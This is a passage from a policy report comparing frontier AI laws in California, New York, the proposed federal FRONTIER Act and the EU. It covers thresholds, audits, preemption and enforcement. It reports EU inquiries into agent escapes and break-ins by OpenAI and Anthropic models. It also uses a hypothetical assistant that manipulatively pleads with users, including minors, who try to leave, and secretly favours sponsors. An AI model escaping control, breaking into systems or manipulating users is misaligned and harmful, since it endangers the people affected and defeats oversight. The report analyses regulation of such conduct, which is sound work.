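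The bill defines imminent catastrophic risk loosely. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys more than $1 billion of property, in one of several listed ways. It is imminent if it is "present or impending". Read literally, this could include a present risk of a disaster that is years away. But the bill also makes these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That would make it harder to repeat June's use of export controls, though officials could try to give another reason.

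### Safe enough by whose standard?

Suppose a developer's framework commits it to testing every model for hacking skill and lets the chief executive decide whether to release a dangerous one. If the company runs the tests and the chief executive releases a dangerous model, an auditor who checks only whether the company followed its framework would have to pass the company.

In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) says the main weakness of current policy is that no existing law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to deal adequately with the risks. ARI adds that each of the three leading developers has retreated from its own commitments or worked around them in the past two years. OpenAI's and Anthropic's changes to their policies fit that description. California's law would not prevent such a retreat, since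 a developer may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The objection applies to the state laws, but not to every law and proposal. The EU already requires developers of models with systemic risk to reduce that risk. The FRONTIER Act would make very large developers hire a licensed assessor to judge whether their precautions achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill does not list ignoring the assessor's advice as a punishable violation, but a developer would have to describe how it will respond, and the assessor would have to tell the government if it finds an imminent danger. The Commerce Department would also set minimum requirements for frameworks, which could supply part of the missing standard.

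The bill defines precautions as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 1 in 300 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster (invented figures). The expected loss is about $33 billion, so the model passes. An assessor who put the chance at 1 in 100 would calculate a loss of $100 billion and fail the model. There is very little evidence for such estimates.

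ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes minimum federal standards for companies' frameworks. Regulators could not revise these standards to give the public less protection. Government examiners would check whether a company follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. ARI models this work partly on the Federal Reserve's continuous supervision of the largest banks. Private assessors could help later, but the government would always judge whether frameworks are adequate. An emergency order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

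The two proposals also treat private assessors differently. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would choose and pay its own assessor, and people harmed in a catastrophe could sue the assessor only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. ARI would pass the fees through a fund run by the regulator, and it opposes immunity for assessors on whom public safety depends. ARI's approach is safer if the government has enough skilled examiners. The federal testing centre's budget is $10 million a year, so ARI's plan would need much more money before it could work.

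### Which companies escape?

Three invented companies illustrate which companies these rules cover. The first, a frontier developer, earns $8 billion a year, spends $12 billion on AI, and has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. The second, a small laboratory, earns $30 million and spends $80 million. It distilled a model that is strong at hacking from the outputs of a larger company's model, using only 10^24 operations for its own training. The third, a companion app, earns $50 million a year and runs on an open model trained with 7.5 × 10^23 operations.

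| Trigger | Frontier developer | Small laboratory | Companion app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over $1 billion a year on AI research and development (Ball and Ramakrishnan) | Covered | Escapes | Escapes |
| 10^26 operations (basic duties in the three states and the FRONTIER Act) | Covered | Escapes | Escapes |
| 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue (higher tier in the three states) | Covered | Escapes | Escapes |
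| FRONTIER Act's large and very large tiers | Covered by both | Escapes | Escapes |
| 10^26 operations and $100 million a year on training (ARI) | Covered | Escapes | Escapes |
| EU systemic risk: 10^25 operations, or equivalent capabilities | Covered | Covered only if the Commission designates the model | Escapes |
| Measured hacking skill | Covered | Covered if someone tests the model | Escapes |
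| New York's chatbot law for minors | Covered if it offers a chatbot | Covered if it offers a chatbot | Covered |

No rule triggered by money or 10^26 operations applies to the laboratory, even though its model could help an attacker. The operations used to train its teacher model do not count towards its total. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders do extend to models trained largely on a restricted model's outputs. However, they bind only the developer, its corporate group and successors, and people who knowingly act with them, so an independent laboratory could carry on.

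Regulators could not solve this by lowering the FRONTIER Act's thresholds, because the bill only lets them raise the figures. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and need another law. It ordered an annual review of the definitions, but changing them would still require new legislation.

The app's maker meets the FRONTIER Act's $50 million revenue test, with $150 million in sales over three years, but it has not trained a frontier model. Under New York's law, too, companies that only use others' models or build applications on them are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The rule is less clear when an app maker fine-tunes an open model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The laws count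 both the original training run and later fine-tuning, so under a strict reading the app maker might be a frontier developer.

Rules based on revenue also cover different companies from rules based on spending. A laboratory that had raised $3 billion from investors, spent $1.5 billion a year and sold nothing would meet the sample company clause. If it had trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, it would have basic duties under the state laws and the FRONTIER Act, but their higher tiers would not apply because it had no revenue. Such a company could develop its most dangerous model in secret, without customers. A company that spent $2 billion on many models, each trained with just under 10^26 operations, would meet the sample clause but would not be covered by the state laws.

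### Could the same law cover incentives?

A law that regulates a company's conduct could also cover what the company optimises for. The existing frontier laws don't, because they concern catastrophic risk. The hypothetical assistant's engagement reward harms 15,000 people a year, but one at a time, so the harm would not count as a catastrophe under California's law, which requires a single incident.

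Ball and Ramakrishnan come closest to proposing that companies disclose what their products are optimised for. They suggest that developers publish an up-to-date "model spec" for each public model, describing how it should behave. If the spec promised that a chatbot would let users leave, outsiders could test the promise, but a company could publish the spec without revealing that its training rewarded longer conversations. ARI includes harmful manipulation among the risks that frameworks must cover, with an emphasis on large influence operations, but it does not propose this kind of disclosure. The Federal Trade Commission's orders about revenue from engagement come closer than either proposal, but they are part of an investigation and do not create a standing duty.

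A legislature could add the duty to an existing audit. The auditor would check a large developer's list of optimisation signals against its internal records. This would cost less than a separate inspection because the auditor would already be inside the company.

The trigger would need to change, though, because a $500 million revenue threshold would leave out the companion app. A threshold based on the number of users could include it. The duty would also have to cover more than training. An app maker that trained no models could truthfully report that it used no reward while instructing its chatbot to plead with anyone who tried to leave.

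## Dividing the work among laws and authorities

Utah came close to combining these targets in one law. HB 286, a bill by the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, used the same compute and revenue thresholds as California. It would have required the largest developers to publish a safety plan and to have a child protection plan for any chatbot with a million monthly users that minors could foreseeably reach. The White House told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Even if it had passed, the bill would not have covered a companion app running on another company's model, because both requirements applied only to the largest developers.

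Legislatures end up with several targets mainly because they usually deal with one harm at a time. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) reports that around 1,400 state AI bills had been introduced by July 2026, most of them about a single use, such as deepfakes or property fraud. Congress also divides the work by committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) explains that the Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026, would have gone to as many as eight committees as a single bill. The two representatives split it up, and its safety rules became the FRONTIER Act.

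Fiefia suggests dividing the work by how far the harm reaches. The federal government would handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and states would keep child safety, deepfakes and fraud. A stolen model can hurt people in every state, and testing a model's hacking ability may require classified information. A state attorney general can hear from the families of teenagers harmed by a chatbot and sue without such testing or information. But California is home to most of the country's AI companies, so its rules on developers affect people everywhere.

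### Overriding state law without Congress

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Seventeen Republican governors had opposed the ban. Supporters later tried to add a ban to that year's defence bill but failed.

President Trump then acted without Congress by issuing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, published as the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order could not cancel a state law by itself. It created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws and directed the Commerce Department to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. It also directed White House staff to draft a preemption bill that spared child safety laws. That exception applies only to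 the draft bill, so the task force could still sue over a child safety law.

Colorado rewrote its AI Act before any court had ruled on challenges from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado may have had other reasons for the rewrite, but a lawsuit can put pressure on a state even if the federal government would eventually lose.

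The order also instructed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to explain when federal law overrides state laws that change a model's "truthful outputs". In a July proposal, the FTC (2026) argued that a company that secretly steers its model towards an ideological goal may be deceiving its customers, so a state law that forces it to do so is "impliedly preempted" by federal law.

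EPIC, a privacy group, replies that obeying a consumer protection law is not deception, and that only Congress can override state AI laws. In a joint comment with two other groups, the digital rights group EFF (2026) adds that the FTC would be deciding which AI outputs are accurate enough, and that the First Amendment forbids this. The FTC's theory also applies only if the company hides the adjustment, so a company that told users about it could obey both the state and federal governments. EFF thinks, however, that the disclaimers in the proposal would make the free speech problem worse.

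The same theory might apply to business models. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) describes it as covering outputs distorted to serve undisclosed objectives instead of the ones users request or reasonably expect. On that reading, it would cover a travel assistant that secretly favoured an airline for a commission, but not a labelled advertisement or a reward for long conversations.

### From a three-year freeze to a federal minimum

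For three years, the June draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* concluded that laws on companion bots would have survived. But the kind of rule on engagement with the strongest evidence behind it forbids developers to reward longer conversations during training. The draft would probably have blocked a state law of that kind, because it would regulate development.

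On 16 June, 203 state legislators (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent) asked Congress to drop the provision. In a letter quoted by Americans for Responsible Innovation, they objected that it would override state laws on every AI model without a federal framework to replace them. They feared losing laws on discrimination against workers and homebuyers, and laws on models trained on child abuse material. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but thought the preemption clause made it harmful overall.

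The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, narrowed its preemption clause. Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage those risks, or incident reporting. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as the clause's targets. The clause would not block a state ban on rewarding long conversations, which falls outside all three areas.

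Section 9(c) contains savings clauses, which list what the bill leaves to the states:

- general laws that do not single out AI developers, such as the law of fraud
- rules on how deployers and users employ AI, so long as they put no duties on developers about training, testing or releasing models
- laws that protect minors from AI, including rules on age checks and parental controls
- rules on state governments' own use of AI

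These clauses leave a gap. The FRONTIER Act puts duties only on frontier developers, but Section 9(d) extends protection from state law to almost any company that builds a model. The bill would require nothing of the hypothetical small laboratory with the distilled hacking model, and no state could make the laboratory report a theft of the model or submit to a safety audit.

On 19 November 2026 Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that would close much of this gap. Its "floor preemption" would make the federal rules a minimum and let stricter state laws survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that Trahan has not released the full text. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

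It can be hard to say which of two laws is stricter. Suppose the final bill gave developers five days to report any loss of control, even one that hurt nobody. New York gives them 72 hours, but normally counts a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. A court that compared the laws as a whole might strike down New York's. If it compared them clause by clause, a developer might have to meet both New York's shorter deadline and the bill's broader definition.

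### One rulebook or a minimum

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, wants a single national standard. Its chief economist estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. More than 90% of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, which the CCIA assumed rather than measured.

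Its more practical argument is that rules can conflict. At a debate on 1 December, Matt Schruers, the head of the CCIA, said that some laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the information needed to do so (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Small businesses might leave states where compliance costs too much.

The frontier laws are a poor example of this problem because a developer that reports every incident within 72 hours meets both New York's deadline and California's 15-day one. Laws on children and chatbots conflict more, and their definitions also differ, but the FRONTIER Act would leave them in place. The Act would therefore remove the differences that developers can most easily handle and keep the ones Schruers complained about.

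Alan Butler, who heads EPIC, wants Congress to adopt the strongest protections the states have passed. Under his proposal, courts could strike down a state rule only where it directly conflicted with federal law. Fiefia argues that states can test different approaches before Congress chooses one, and said during the debate that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

Fiefia and Butler did not expect a comprehensive federal law within a year, and Schruers doubted that any legislation would be comprehensive. Democrats will control both houses from January, but their 56 Senate seats are short of the 60 normally needed to end debate, and Trump could veto a bill. States will probably keep making most of the rules in the meantime.

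### How the European layers fit together

The EU has fewer disputes of this kind because its regulations apply directly in every member state. Its difficulty is fitting together laws written for different products. Four layers matter most for AI:

| Layer | Covers | Applies from | Main enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: banned practices | AI that manipulates people or exploits their vulnerabilities and causes significant harm | February 2025 | National authorities |
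| AI Act: high-risk uses | Listed purposes, such as hiring and credit scoring | August 2026 in the original act; in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying it to December 2027 at the latest | National authorities |
| AI Act: general-purpose models | Developers, with further duties for systemic risk | August 2025, with Commission enforcement from August 2026 | European Commission |
| Digital Services Act | Online platforms and search engines, among others | February 2024, and 2023 for the first very large services | National authorities, and the Commission for the largest services |

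The ban on manipulation comes closest to a rule on engagement. It applies to techniques that materially distort someone's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The distortion can be the aim or the effect, so the ban may cover a chatbot that learned to plead with users without anyone intending it. A company could answer that the ban's text refers to "purposefully" manipulative techniques. A regulator would also need evidence that repeated pleading causes significant harm.

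If one company builds both the model and the chatbot, the Commission's AI Office can supervise both under the AI Act. If a small firm builds a companion app on someone else's model, a national authority normally supervises the app.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's first big test of its powers over models concerns the break-ins of summer 2026. It has sent OpenAI and Anthropic two requests each for information and received the replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). It wants to know how many incidents there were, which affected European companies, and how the two developers have changed their risk assessments since. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission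 confirms only that it is assessing the replies. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The legal question is whether the AI Act covers a model that a company is still testing. Some lawyers say it covers only models on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a Commission official as saying that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as the official said happened with Hugging Face. On that view, the duty to prevent an escape would begin only after the escape. The theory from Bloomberg's sources is more workable. They say the break-ins show a failure to assess risks during internal research.

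### One assistant in California and the EU

Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, earns $3 billion a year, and offers a free general assistant that shows ads. The assistant remembers past conversations, teenagers use it as a friend, and it is very good at hacking. It has 60 million monthly users in the EU. The table shows the main rules that would apply to the company's conduct.

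| Conduct | California | EU | Overlap or gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can break into well-defended networks | SB 53's safety framework | AI Act duties on systemic risk | Overlap |
| The assistant pleads with a 15-year-old who says goodbye | SB 1119's risk assessment and audits, plus lawsuits over design | Manipulation ban if the harm is significant, plus consumer law | Overlap |
| It pleads with an adult | Mainly lawsuits over design | Manipulation ban if the harm is significant, plus consumer law | Gap for small harms in California |
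| It secretly favours sponsors | Law on deceptive business practices | Consumer law on hidden advertising | Overlap with other consumer rules, but hard to detect |
| The developer rewards longer conversations with adults | No specific rule | No specific rule | Gap |
| An unreleased version breaks into a company and injures nobody | Usually no report due | Disputed | Possible gap |

The EU's high-risk rules would apply only if someone used the assistant for a listed purpose, such as ranking job applicants. Whether the Digital Services Act applies depends on whether the assistant searches the web. A private conversation with a chatbot is neither a search engine nor a platform for sharing posts, but the Commission could treat the web search function as a search engine, and 60 million users would put it above the threshold of 45 million. The company would then have to assess and reduce risks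 to minors and to users' well-being. The existing ban on profiling minors for advertising would still not apply, because it covers online platforms but not search engines. The proposed Digital Fairness Act would extend that ban to the assistant.

The overlaps burden the company, but they also let one regulator catch what another misses. The gap on engagement is more serious. Each conversation with an adult may do too little harm to justify a lawsuit or count as significant, even if millions of them together do a lot. A law on the training reward could cover this harm.

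Nobody is clearly responsible for how the features interact. Advertising pays for free accounts, which let more people try to use the model for attacks. In the earlier hypothetical example, free access tripled the number of successful attacks. The Commission could raise this under the duty to reduce systemic risk, but California could check only whether the company had followed its own framework, which might not mention free accounts.

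Two layers can also conflict. The company would want to know who its users are so that it can keep attackers out, but child protection laws encourage it to collect less user data. A legislature could resolve the conflict by allowing anonymous accounts for ordinary conversation and requiring identification for advanced hacking tools.

### What each authority needs in order to enforce

An authority needs access to a model and expert testers to check the model's hacking skill. The Commission has the power to evaluate models, but it still needs people who can test them. Nearly five months after the Hugging Face break-in, it was assessing written answers.

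The FRONTIER Act would let licensed assessors of very large developers access unredacted records at any time. State attorneys general could choose to receive audit and incident reports and could sue for up to $1 million per violation per day. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) said similar powers in the June draft keep the federal government from being "a single point of failure". But a state office without technical staff could do little with a report on a model's hacking skill. Schruers also argues that lawmakers must first define what an audit measures.

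A regulator needs internal metrics to check for engagement optimisation. If the developer of the hypothetical assistant described earlier randomly assigned 10,000 users to a version with the engagement reward and 10,000 to a version without it, it would expect 20 people to be harmed in the first group and 5 in the second, a difference that chance would rarely produce. A state with a million users would have about 2,000 cases a year but no comparison group. A regulator would therefore learn more about the cause from the developer's experiment with 20,000 people than from all of the state's cases.

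To address harm to teenagers, an authority needs records from families, hospitals and courts, as well as the conversations. These records show which harms are serious enough to pursue, and lawsuits can force a company to produce the rest, but this evidence arrives late.

The Commission could combine most of this evidence for the assistant in the example. It can evaluate the model, and it can demand data on how the product works if the search function brings the assistant under the Digital Services Act. In California, incident reports on frontier models go to the state's emergency services office, while consumer cases usually go to the attorney general or private lawyers. If the emergency services office learned that attackers were using free accounts, it would ordinarily have no reason to tell the lawyers investigating the advertising that paid for those accounts.
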